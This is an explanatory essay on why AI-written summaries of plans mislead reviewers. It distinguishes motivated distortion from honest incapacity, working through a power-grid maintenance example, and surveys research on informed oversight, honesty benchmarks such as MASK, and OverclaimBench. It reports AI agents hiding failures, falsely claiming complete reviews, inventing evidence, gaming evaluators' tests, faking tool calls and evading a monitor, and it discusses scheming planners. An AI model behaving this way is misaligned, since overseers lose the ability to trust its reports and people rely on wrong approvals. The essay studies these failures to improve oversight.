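# Dishonest summaries and impossible summaries: two reasons why accounts of AI plans fail, and when a separate summarizer helps

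## Why people review summaries of AI plans, and who might write them

A plan summary is a short account of a plan that an AI system, the planner, has drawn up. The reviewer is the person or body that approves or rejects the plan, and they rely on the summary because the plan itself is too long or too technical for them to read. The summarizer, which writes the summary, may be the planner or a separate AI.

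A summary of an AI's plan can mislead for two reasons. The writer may gain from making the plan look better than it is. Or the writer may be honest and still fail, because what the reviewer needed to know was too hard to find in the plan or too hard to explain. AI safety researchers have proposed having a separate AI write the summary, since it has less reason to flatter the plan, but this alone doesn't make a hard plan easier to explain.

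### A power grid and a hospital

Suppose a city's electricity utility asks an AI to plan a year of maintenance on the power grid. The plan has 10,000 switching actions, each of which opens or closes a switch so that crews can work safely on a dead line or bring it back into service. The plan saves the utility a good deal of money, but at one point two outages overlap and leave a hospital without backup power. Either outage alone would be harmless. The summary that reaches the utility's review board covers the savings, the schedule and the crews, but doesn't mention that the hospital will lose its backup power.

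The board could have an engineer read the whole plan. At a minute per action, reading all 10,000 actions would take about 167 hours, or a little over four working weeks, and a utility might well pay for that. But the engineer could read every line and still miss the danger to the hospital, because it comes from a pair of actions. The plan contains just under 50 million pairs, and checking them all at one second each would take nearly seven years of office hours. The engineer wouldn't need to check every pair, since most never coincide in time, and grid software could test for a hospital that loses its backup. But somebody would have to think to ask for that test, which already takes some of the understanding that the board lacks.

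People also skip things they could read. When Google began to show summaries in place of the full reasoning text of its Gemini models, Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, said that very few people read that text in the Gemini app, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. This is weak evidence about a review board, because users of a chat app have no duty to read anything, but a board with forty plans on its agenda would still feel some temptation to skip the full text.

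The board could instead refuse every plan it does not fully understand. That would protect the hospital but give up the savings, and the lost savings would grow as planners got further ahead of the engineers who check them.

### What the summary has to achieve

A plan summary should lead the reviewer to the same decision they would make if they fully understood the plan. Let D(P) be the decision the reviewer would make about plan P after understanding all of it, and let d(S) be the decision they would make after reading only the summary S. The summary succeeds when d(S) = D(P). A decision-relevant fact is a fact about the plan that would change the reviewer's decision if they understood it. The hospital is one, because a board that knew about it would reject the plan and ask for one of the two outages to move.

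The summary of the grid plan may fail this standard even if every sentence in it is true. A summary that left out 9,998 of the 10,000 actions could meet the standard, if the two it described were the right two and none of the others would surprise the reader.

A summarizer should be judged by the reviewer's own values. If it steers the board towards a decision the board would have rejected with full understanding, it has failed, even if the city ends up better off. A single correct decision is weak evidence that a summarizer works, because one that called every plan sound would still produce the right decision whenever the plan was sound. The test therefore has to cover the whole range of plans, good and bad, that the reviewer is likely to face.

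### Who writes it, and what "independent" can mean

The simplest arrangement is for the planner to summarize its own plan. This takes almost no extra work, and the planner has already worked through the plan. Alternatively, a separate system can read the plan and write an independent summary. The summarizer can be independent in its weights, its reward or its access to the plan, and it can easily be independent in one of these ways but not the others.

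Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. If the utility asks for a summary in a new session with the same model, the summarizer has the same weights, along with any habits and blind spots that training produced. A different model has different weights, but its habits and blind spots may still be similar, because AI companies train their models on much the same text by much the same methods.

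A summarizer with its own weights can still have the same incentive as the planner. If the utility trains a second model to write summaries and scores each one by whether the board approved the plan, that model will learn to write summaries that win approval. Separate reward means that the summarizer is not rewarded when the reviewer approves the plan. It is harder to decide what to reward instead, because scoring a summary properly requires knowing D(P), and the board asked for a summary because nobody had worked out D(P).

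Access is the easiest of these to overlook. A summarizer that sees only the planner's write-up cannot restore what the planner left out. If the write-up omits the hospital, the summary will too, even if the summarizer is honest, has its own weights and was trained with a reward that doesn't encourage dishonesty. The summarizer needs to see the 10,000 actions themselves and, in this case, a map of the network, because a list of switches does not show which lines feed the hospital.

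A fully independent summary is therefore one written by a separate system that works from the plan itself and earns no reward when the reviewer approves.

### From informed oversight to split models

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, described what he called the informed oversight problem, in which an overseer has to judge an agent's actions without knowing everything the agent knows about them. Taylor (2016) made informed oversight one of eight topics in a machine learning research agenda.

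*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) states the problem formally. An agent A produces an output y. An overseer B cares about the output's true value, U(y), but can only look at y and assign a reward, B(y). The incentives are sound if A cannot predict the direction in which B(y) will err as an estimate of U(y), because A then gets the most reward by making U(y) as high as it can. If A can predict an error, it can exploit that error to get more reward. For example, a planner that knows about the hospital also knows that the board is overrating the plan.

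The overseer, B, may be smarter than A and still fail to evaluate A's output y, because A may have had thoughts while producing y that B never had. In one of jessicat's examples, A solves a Sudoku puzzle and gives B only some of the numbers. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions B finds do not match A's numbers, so B cannot tell whether A's numbers belong to any complete solution. In another example, B wants cat pictures with no hidden messages. B cannot tell which pictures contain messages and has to give them all the same score, so A has no reason to leave messages out.

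A commenter on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of the same text in an online encyclopedia, noticed a difference between these two cases that matters for summaries. The Sudoku agent can prove that its answer is good by showing the rest of the puzzle, and B can easily reward it for doing so. With the cat pictures, a short proof can show guilt but not innocence. The commenter suggested that the real question is how to draw out the negative arguments. The grid plan is like the cat pictures. One sentence naming the two outages shows what is wrong with the plan, but no single sentence can show that a plan contains no such pair.

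One way to draw out the negative arguments is to reward the agent for giving them. Christiano raised the possibility of training an agent to produce an action together with an explanation, and rewarding it for the sum of the overseer's rating of the action and a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders described a problem with this in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*. When a good explanation would lower the rating, the agent tends either to choose actions that can be explained well but are not necessarily good, or to choose actions that look good and withhold the explanation. A planner trained this way gains reward for mentioning the hospital but loses reward when the board's opinion of the plan falls. If the loss is larger than the gain, the planner leaves the hospital out.

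Saunders proposed fixing the incentive without adding a second writer. The overseer would rate each action before reading its explanation but after reading all earlier ones, and would reward explanations only for new information. A planner could then present a flawed plan once and be rewarded for both the plan and the explanation that revealed its flaw, but the overseer would recognise the trick the second time. This depends on treating each plan as a separate episode, so that the planner does not withhold an honest explanation to protect later rewards. It also means rating a bad plan highly the first time, which is tolerable in training but much less so on a live grid. Saunders also cautioned that an agent might be able to carry out a deceptive strategy for some time before it could explain it well, even with nothing to gain from hiding it, because explaining may be the harder task.

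In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed dividing the work between two models instead. One, first called the Shoggoth and later the Mind, reasons to a conclusion. The other, the Face, reads the reasoning and the conclusion and writes what the user sees. Companies train their models to give answers that people like, and in a single model this training can affect the reasoning as well as the writing. With two models, the training to please people applies to the Face, so the Mind is less likely to learn to reason in flattering terms. Researchers have since trained such pairs in experiments.

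However, the Face would not make a good summarizer for the review board. It has its own weights and reads the actual reasoning, but it is still rewarded for pleasing the reader. A later variant comes closer to what the board needs by adding a third model that is rewarded for accurate summaries.

### What AI companies show their users in late 2026

Commercial products already contain a similar split. The leading companies sell reasoning models, which write out a long working text, the chain of thought, before they answer. Outside developers see at most a summary of it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for Claude models up to Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models returned the summary by default, while Fable 5.2 and the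 other recent models return an empty field unless the developer requests the summary. OpenAI likewise withholds the raw reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra and supplies a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes much the same arrangement for Gemini 3.5, with summaries that developers can switch on.

Anthropic cites preventing misuse as a reason for hiding the raw text. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, presents protecting exact reasoning traces as a safety measure against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs. These stated reasons have little to do with helping anyone review a plan.

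The utility can therefore give another company's model the switching plan and the network map, but not the planner's raw reasoning, which only the planner's maker can supply. It is uncertain how much the utility loses without that reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer. There may also be less of it to read. In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race into "unmonitorability", and co-wrote a 2025 position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report how far people can monitor their models' reasoning.

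A summary of a planner's reasoning differs from a summary of its plan. If the planner never considered the two outages together, the most faithful summary of its reasoning would not mention the hospital, but a summary of the plan should.

The board that approved the grid plan has only the summary, so it can't tell why the hospital was left out. The writer may have omitted it because the writer gained from the board's approval. Or perhaps no writer, even an honest one, could have found that fact among 10,000 actions and made the board understand it.

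## Motivated distortion and honest incapacity defined

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to imagine that the planner knows just as much about the grid and writes just as well, but earns no reward for the board's approval. If its summary would then make the board see the danger to the hospital, the original summary was motivated distortion. If the board would still miss the danger, the failure was honest incapacity.

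As before, D(P) is the decision the reviewer would make if they fully understood plan P, and d(S) is the decision they make after reading summary S. Let S₁ be the summary the writer actually produces, and S₀ the summary the same writer would produce with no stake in approval. The summary misleads the reviewer when d(S₁) ≠ D(P). The failure is distortion if S₀ would have led to the fully informed decision, so that d(S₀) = D(P), and incapacity if it would not.

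A language model doesn't write the same summary every time, so comparing rates makes more sense. Suppose a planner's summaries lead the board to approve 30 of 100 flawed plans, and the same planner with no stake would mislead the board about 12 of them. Distortion then accounts for 18 of the failures and incapacity for the other 12.

With the stake removed, the imagined writer must still aim to inform the board, because a writer with nothing to gain from any outcome might otherwise hand in a blank page.

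These definitions classify the summary, not the writer's character. A planner might set out to hide the hospital even though the board would not have understood its most candid account. That counts as incapacity because candour would not have changed the decision, but the board would still have good reason to distrust that planner next time.

### Where incapacity arises

An honest writer may not know the fact. A summarizer that reads the 10,000 switching actions one at a time may never connect the two outages, and then it has nothing to report. A planner can also miss facts about its own plan, since it can find a cheap schedule without taking the hospital into account.

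A writer may also know the fact but have no short way to express it in the reader's concepts. The hospital example is easy to describe because everyone on the board knows what a power cut is. Suppose instead that 300 of the actions together change how the grid responds to a sudden fault, and that the planner recognises the dangerous pattern from a model of the grid it learned in training. Engineers may have no name for this pattern. A full account might run to hundreds of pages, while a one-line version ("the grid becomes more fragile in March") gives the board little reason to turn down a plan that saves money.

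Or the writer states the fact, but the reader can't understand it. Grid engineers use "N-1" for the rule that the network must survive the loss of any one component. A summary might report that the plan breaches N-1 at the substation that supplies the hospital. An engineer would recognize the problem, but a board of accountants and councillors might miss it and read on to the savings.

Sometimes a plainer sentence would have worked, such as "one more fault would black out the hospital", and the writer lacked a skill that another writer might have. Incapacity is relative when this writer cannot inform the reviewer but another available writer could. It is absolute when no available writer could, and this is the only kind of incapacity that a different choice of summarizer cannot fix.

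Even absolute incapacity depends on which summarizers the utility can get this year, how much the board is willing to read, and who sits on the board. If grid engineers replaced the accountants on the board, some of the incapacity would disappear. Absolute incapacity is also hard to establish, because another summarizer might succeed after ten have failed.

### How researchers define dishonesty and error

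Most published definitions start from what a system believes. The *Singapore Consensus* is a list of AI safety research priorities that grew out of a conference in April 2025. Its first edition (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines dishonesty as stating something the system believes to be false, and incompetence as stating something false that the system believes to be true. It adds that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model believes to be true.

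*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps much the same definition of dishonesty but redefines incompetence as a failure to form accurate beliefs. It also makes a weaker claim about reading beliefs from a model's internal workings. The 2025 edition says some techniques "can determine" what a system takes to be true, whereas the 2026 edition says they "can suggest" it.

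These terms don't fit the grid summary well. Every sentence in it may be true, so a planner that knew about the hospital and left it out was not dishonest in this sense. Incompetence covers a writer that never noticed the overlapping outages, but not one that noticed them and couldn't explain the danger, because that writer's beliefs were accurate.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) turned the belief-based definition into a test. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the listener to accept it, and inaccuracy as holding a false belief. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The researchers record the model's answer under pressure and also ask about the proposition neutrally three times, adding two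 related questions if the answer is a yes or no. Consistent neutral answers count as the model's belief. Another model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claim made under pressure with the neutral one. If the neutral answers conflict, the model has "no belief" on the point, and the benchmark doesn't count it as lying.

The neutral question nearly removes the stake, since the same model answers it with the same knowledge but without the pressure. After GPT-4o answered, Ren and colleagues also asked it a follow-up question meant to take it out of whatever role it had been playing. Excluding evasive answers, its reports of whether it had lied agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

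Their results suggest that honesty and accuracy are separate. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87 between compute and accuracy) but also to lie more readily under pressure (−0.60 between compute and honesty).

Those models are now old, and scores have risen a lot. The top honesty score on Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's leaderboard, is about 96%, against 60% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the score is the share of answers that are not lies, so it includes evasive answers and cases where the model has no stable belief, which together make up roughly 25–35% of responses. Newer models also don't always improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more likely to follow an instruction to assert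 a false claim when it judges the claim to be low-harm.

MASK's designers built the intent to mislead into its scenarios, so MASK doesn't check for intent in each example. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, object that a model may take such a scenario for fiction. In one example, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a secure facility has had a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it included stage directions about its rigid posture and unflinching eyes. If the model took the scenario for fiction, its false assurance wasn't an attempt to deceive anyone.

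The utility would also learn little about its planner from a perfect score, because Ren and colleagues deliberately test only for explicit falsehoods. A model could leave a hospital out of every summary and still never count as lying.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, want software engineers to treat dishonest reports as defects that they can specify, test for and repair. They define an "honesty bug" as an explicit claim that conflicts with the system's own judgment at the time of reporting, in a setting that requires faithful communication. For a proposition p, let J(p) be 1 if the system judges p true and 0 if it judges p false, and let Y(p) be 1 if its report claims p is true and 0 if it claims p is false. The system has an honesty bug if faithful reporting is required and J(p) ≠ Y(p) for some p on which both are definite. A player who lies in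 the party game Werewolf has no honesty bug, because the game permits deception. A model that cites a non-existent paper it believes to be real doesn't have one either, because its claim matches its judgment.

In Xiao and colleagues' main example, an agent runs a set of software tests, notes in its working text that one failed, and then reports that all passed. This is an honesty bug, assuming the working text reflects the agent's judgment. Without the working text, the log would still show that the report was false, but the verdict on honesty would be "inconclusive", because the agent might have misread the log. Xiao and colleagues accept only the original working text as direct evidence, not a summary of it. The leading vendors withhold the original, so a utility that buys a commercial planner has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the planner's answers to later questions.

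Omissions, implied claims and differences in confidence also fall outside this definition. The board could bring the hospital case within it by asking outright whether any hospital loses its backup supply during the year, but the board would have to think of the question first. If asked, a planner that knew that one does and answered no would have an honesty bug.

The counterfactual definition covers omissions because it depends on the board's decision, not on whether each sentence is true. Its drawback is that nobody can observe the summary a writer would have produced without its stake, whereas a tester can at least ask a model a neutral question and read the answer.

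### The parallel with proofs

Computer scientists make a similar distinction in the theory of interactive proofs, where a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true. A proof system is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement. It is sound if no prover, however clever or dishonest, can convince the verifier of a false one. Both definitions usually allow a small probability of error.

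The summarizer plays the role of the prover, and the board plays the verifier. If a distorted summary wins approval for the grid plan, soundness has failed, because the board has been convinced that the plan contains nothing they would object to when it does. Completeness fails when even an honest writer cannot get the board to see a real danger, such as the one to the hospital. Fixing one problem does not necessarily fix the other. A board that accepted no claims would satisfy soundness but not completeness, because an honest writer could not convince it of anything.

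The parallel is loose. Soundness doesn't depend on motive, so incapacity can break it as well as completeness. An honest summarizer that overlooked the two outages and tells the board the plan is safe has still convinced it of a falsehood. The defaults also differ, since a verifier rejects a statement unless it receives a convincing proof, while a board will often approve a plan unless it hears an objection. If the writer can't convey a danger, the board may therefore approve the plan as if the danger didn't exist.

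Completeness also requires only that some honest prover can succeed. It still holds if one summarizer cannot explain the danger but another can, so only absolute incapacity, where no summarizer can explain the danger, corresponds to a failure of completeness.

A prover and a verifier start from a statement they both know, but a summarizer has to choose which of the many truths about a plan to include. It can prove beyond doubt that the crews will finish on time without ever mentioning the hospital. Mathematicians can also prove soundness because the verifier follows a fixed procedure. Since a board has no such procedure, the order or tone of a summary can change its decision even when the evidence stays the same.

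### Hard cases

The definitions so far leave open when to remove the stake. One could remove it just before the writer begins the summary, or remove it from the training that shaped the writer. The timing matters for a planner that learned in training to oversell its plans but doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's "apparent-success-seeking", a trained tendency to look successful, can take this form.

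Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which other researchers trained a model to assess loan applications. The model summarized each application, and a second copy read the summary and made the decision. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language. It may have been scheming to get past the monitor, or it may have learned a reflex. Smith and colleagues guess it was a reflex because the training was so narrow, but they think confirming this would take further investigation.

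They suggest changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour changes. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, an overselling planner might keep overselling after the utility told it that nothing depended on the board's decision. Removing the stake that late would not change the planner's behaviour, so the habit would count as incapacity.

 

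Trained overselling is motivated distortion rather than honest incapacity. The planner has the knowledge and vocabulary to write a balanced account, but it learned to write a glowing one because it was rewarded for approval in training. The stake to remove therefore includes those rewards.

This is open to dispute, because the same training probably taught the planner much of what it knows about grids. A planner trained without the reward might have different skills, so "the same writer without the stake" may not describe anything definite. Smith and colleagues also draw a different line, because they want to detect strategic deception. They set aside flattery and similar habits on the grounds that developers can measure these and train them away, whereas a strategic deceiver might try to defeat the measurement. A slanted summary misleads a review board equally whether the slant comes from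 strategy or reflex.

A planner can also believe its own excuse. Suppose it notices the overlapping outages but concludes that there is nothing to report because it assumes crews could restore one of the lines within minutes, when the job would actually take hours. Under the belief-based definitions, this planner is honest but mistaken. Under the counterfactual definition, its summary is distorted if it would have checked the restoration time had approval not been at stake. If it would have made the same mistake anyway, the failure is incapacity.

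Some evidence suggests that circumstances can change what a language model believes as well as what it says. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They think the first instruction changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answers were not lies. For a similar reason, Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claim "new evidence" from MASK.

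Classifying the excuse as distortion is questionable because the definition is supposed to hold the planner's knowledge fixed, and applying it here means removing one of the planner's beliefs. One can reply that a false belief was never knowledge. But the board would need to know how the planner came to hold the belief to tell whether it was a convenient one or an ordinary mistake.

False claims can also pass from one system to another. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which collected AI transcripts that people had posted on X, quotes a caption about one model, Opus, lying to another, Gemini, that was refusing to transcribe a video. Suppose the planner's notes falsely state that the hospital keeps its backup supply throughout, and an independent summarizer repeats this in good faith. If the planner wrote the note to win approval, its account is distorted. The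 summarizer's failure is incapacity, and it is relative if another summarizer with a map of the network would have caught the error. Someone who cares only about the page the board reads could fairly object that the whole arrangement produced a distortion, since removing the planner's stake would have corrected that page.

Sometimes an account is wrong only because of incapacity, and nobody in the chain has a stake in what it says. Xiao and colleagues point out that the software around an agent can lose the record of a failed step before the agent writes its report. The agent may then wrongly judge that the step succeeded and faithfully report that judgment.

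A writer may also leave the hospital out because it takes the overlap for a routine matter and wants to keep the summary to one page. This is incapacity, because there was no stake to remove. The writer did not know that the board would care about the overlap. Some would call this carelessness instead, since one more sentence would have been enough. The incapacity is usually relative, because a summarizer that knew the board better would have kept the sentence. But if the board sets a page limit so tight that no writer could fit in everything that matters, the incapacity is absolute until the board agrees to read more.

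The classification is hardest to apply when the summarizer never looked for the missing fact. Suppose the utility trains a separate summarizer on readers' ratings, and the readers reward clear prose because they can't tell a thorough search from a hasty one. The summarizer learns to skim, so it never finds out about the hospital. Because it has no belief about the hospital to contradict, neither MASK nor a test for honesty bugs would catch the failure. It also has no stake in the plan's approval, so the first version of the counterfactual classifies the failure as incapacity.

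Yet the same summarizer could have found the overlap if its training had rewarded looking for such things. It did not do its best to inform the board because of how it was rewarded. The case therefore fits better under distortion, provided that "stake" covers any reward that competes with informing the reader, and that the knowledge held fixed includes whatever the writer could have found out with the access and time it had. "Distortion" is an odd name for a summary that slants nothing, but it is useful here because changing the rewards would fix this failure and would not help a writer that had searched properly and found nothing. The change needed is different from the one that makes a summarizer independent, since a summarizer with no interest in the board's approval can still fail to look for the two outages.

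## How planners come to shade their accounts

A planner can learn to shade its accounts because whoever grades it in training sees only its reports. It can also train on tasks so easy that its reports of success are always true, then keep reporting success on harder tasks even when it fails. Or it can have goals its overseers would reject and knowingly mislead them. Any of these could lead the planner to leave the hospital out of the grid summary, but they need different remedies.

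### When the grader sees only the report

Most language models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training adjusts the first model so that its outputs score higher. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what this process teaches the model when people see only part of what it did.

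In Lang and colleagues' simplest example, an assistant tries to install graphics software and fails. It can let the error message appear or redirect it so that nobody sees it. A person who sees no error can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried the installation. If the person gives the assistant the benefit of the doubt, they prefer the hidden failure to the visible one, and the assistant learns to hide errors. The researchers call this deceptive inflation.

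Let G be the true value of what the model did, and let G_obs be the value a person expects after seeing the evidence. With unlimited data, RLHF trains the model to maximize G_obs rather than G. The person's overestimate is max(0, G_obs − G), and a model can raise its score by increasing this overestimate.

Suppose a safe grid plan is worth 10 points to the utility, and a plan that leaves the hospital without power is worth −40. The grader believes that nine in ten plans are safe when the report mentions no danger. A report that omits the flawed plan's danger then scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5, while one that mentions it scores −40. Moving one of the outages would make the plan safe, but the report would read the same and still score 5, so the planner gains nothing by fixing the flaw. If the grader thought only half of such plans were safe, the report that omits the danger would score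 −15, which is still better than −40. The planner stops gaining from the omission only if the grader also gives −40 to reports that mention no danger.

Suspicion also gives a planner with a completely safe plan a reason to offer too much reassurance. Lang and colleagues use "overjustification" for behaviour that sacrifices something to make a good impression. They prove that, under certain conditions, when RLHF settles on less than the best behaviour, the model inflates its results, overjustifies them, or does both. The problem would disappear if people knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but they would then have little need for a report.

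In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed the effect on real evaluators. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. After RLHF, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points for programs and by 6.0 or 9.4 points for answers, depending on the reward, but correctness barely rose. Evaluators accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%, and with one of the two rewards, 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%.

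In a pilot study, people had judged programs mostly by writing two or three easy tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. Without being asked to, the trained model then produced wrong programs that passed every test an evaluator wrote. Its wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their tests. The question-answering model learned, also without being asked, to invent more persuasive evidence.

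Wen and colleagues also ran the training with true correctness as the reward. That model got better at the task, and it misled people far less often when it was wrong. This comes close to the comparison that defines motivated distortion, since it kept the starting model and training method the same and removed only the gain from looking right. The models were small even for 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the mechanism doesn't depend on size.

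### When success and the report of it never came apart

Suppose a grid planner trains on small networks with a few dozen switching actions. It can quickly check every pair of outages, so it does, and it ends each report by stating that it has checked them all. Training rewards it equally whether it has learned to check the outages and report what it did, or only to end with that sentence. These habits produce different reports only when the planner works on a larger network, say one with 10,000 actions, and checks just some of the pairs. If it has learned only to end with the sentence, it will still report that it checked them all.

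*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) offers this as one possible explanation of why AI agents misreport their work. It is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but not afterwards. The grader may have seen everything and never rewarded a false report, so a better grader would not help. The developer would have to add tasks that the model can't finish and reward it for admitting that.

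OpenAI traced false claims that its o3 model made about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the admission of failure. Smyth and colleagues later tested three GPT-5.6 models, which were released after that change. When these models left part of a review undone, 93.6% of their reports misled the user. One possible reason is that the reviews were long but possible, so the training on impossible tasks may not have carried over to them.

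### A planner that misleads knowingly

A scheming planner has a goal that its overseers would reject, and it knows they would retrain it if they found out. So it behaves well while they are grading it. When it has a plan that serves that goal, it writes a summary that will get the plan approved, leaving out the part the overseers would refuse.

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt explains how ordinary commercial pressure might favour such a system. If training often rewards gaming the grader, the models that score best will be ones that game it. Companies also want models that behave well for customers, and they drop training methods that don't produce them. Together, these pressures favour a model that games its training and looks good everywhere else. A schemer fits that description, but so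 do some models that aren't scheming.

Such a planner could summarize 99 plans accurately and the hundredth falsely, and a test that averaged over all of them would score it very highly. The overselling Greenblatt has seen doesn't look like scheming, but this is only mildly reassuring because, as he notes, a world of schemers who wait and don't get caught would look much like one in which alignment had turned out to be easy. He attributes the overselling to a patchwork of habits and motivated reasoning, and writes that he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way.

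Deliberate deception doesn't require a long-term goal. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. Smyth and colleagues report that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, which gave them a reason to forge the record of their work. Letting a grader see the work is the obvious remedy when it sees only reports, but this remedy can also encourage forgery.

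The difference between knowing and unknowing distortion also matters for detection. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. It did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead through RLHF.

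### OverclaimBench

By late 2025 there was plenty of evidence that agents hide failures. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with faults built in, such as a broken file-reading tool. With that fault, the share of runs that failed to report the problem ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. Some agents that couldn't download a document wrote one themselves and presented it as the download. Instructions meant to prevent this helped only a little.

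But an agent with a broken tool has no honest way to succeed. OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues released in September 2026, uses tasks that an agent can complete. Its five scenarios are a security audit of a billing service, a review of a cloud infrastructure, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a brief for a software team's next round of work. Each has between 100 and 519 documents and one to four planted defects. The prompts put no pressure on the agent and include a request to report how it scoped its review.

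A program checked the log of each run to find which files the agent had opened. The standard was generous, because a file counted if the agent saw one line that appeared in no other file. Another model then judged whether the final report admitted a gap, didn't mention it, or falsely claimed a full review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes "misleading". Twelve models did 20 runs of each scenario, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three involving code, so there were 1,140 runs in total.

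| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Silent about a gap | Claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
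| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they misled the user. Grok mostly misled users by not mentioning what it had skipped, while the Claude models mostly claimed to have read everything.

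Little of this is due to inability. The files for the largest scenario filled 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and no other scenario filled more than 27%. The agent's context included a record of which files it had opened, and admitting a gap takes one sentence. Agents admitted the gap in about a fifth of the incomplete runs, and every model did so at least three times.

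An agent might still have lost track of what it had read, and that could have happened whatever its rewards were. The benchmark includes no claim about intent, and Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training rewards caused the behaviour. The admissions make an innocent mistake hard to believe for most runs, but they don't rule one out in any particular run.

The results do show some ordinary incapacity. Agents failed to report a defect about 17% of the time even when all the evidence for it had entered their context. In follow-up runs on a single faulty proof, some agents restated the faulty step correctly without noting the change, then certified the proof. They may have recognised a familiar argument and stopped checking, but they stated in the same reports that they had checked it line by line.

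The false claims mattered to the people relying on the reviews. Runs that wrongly claimed full coverage missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios large and complicated partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus, which may have made Anthropic's models look worse. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

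A further experiment tested whether agents do better when they can delegate work. Six Claude and GPT models did 1,200 more runs. The instructions required the agent to use subagents (helper agents that each take part of the job) in half the runs and forbade it in the other half. Subagents made the reviews much more thorough. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the average share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600.

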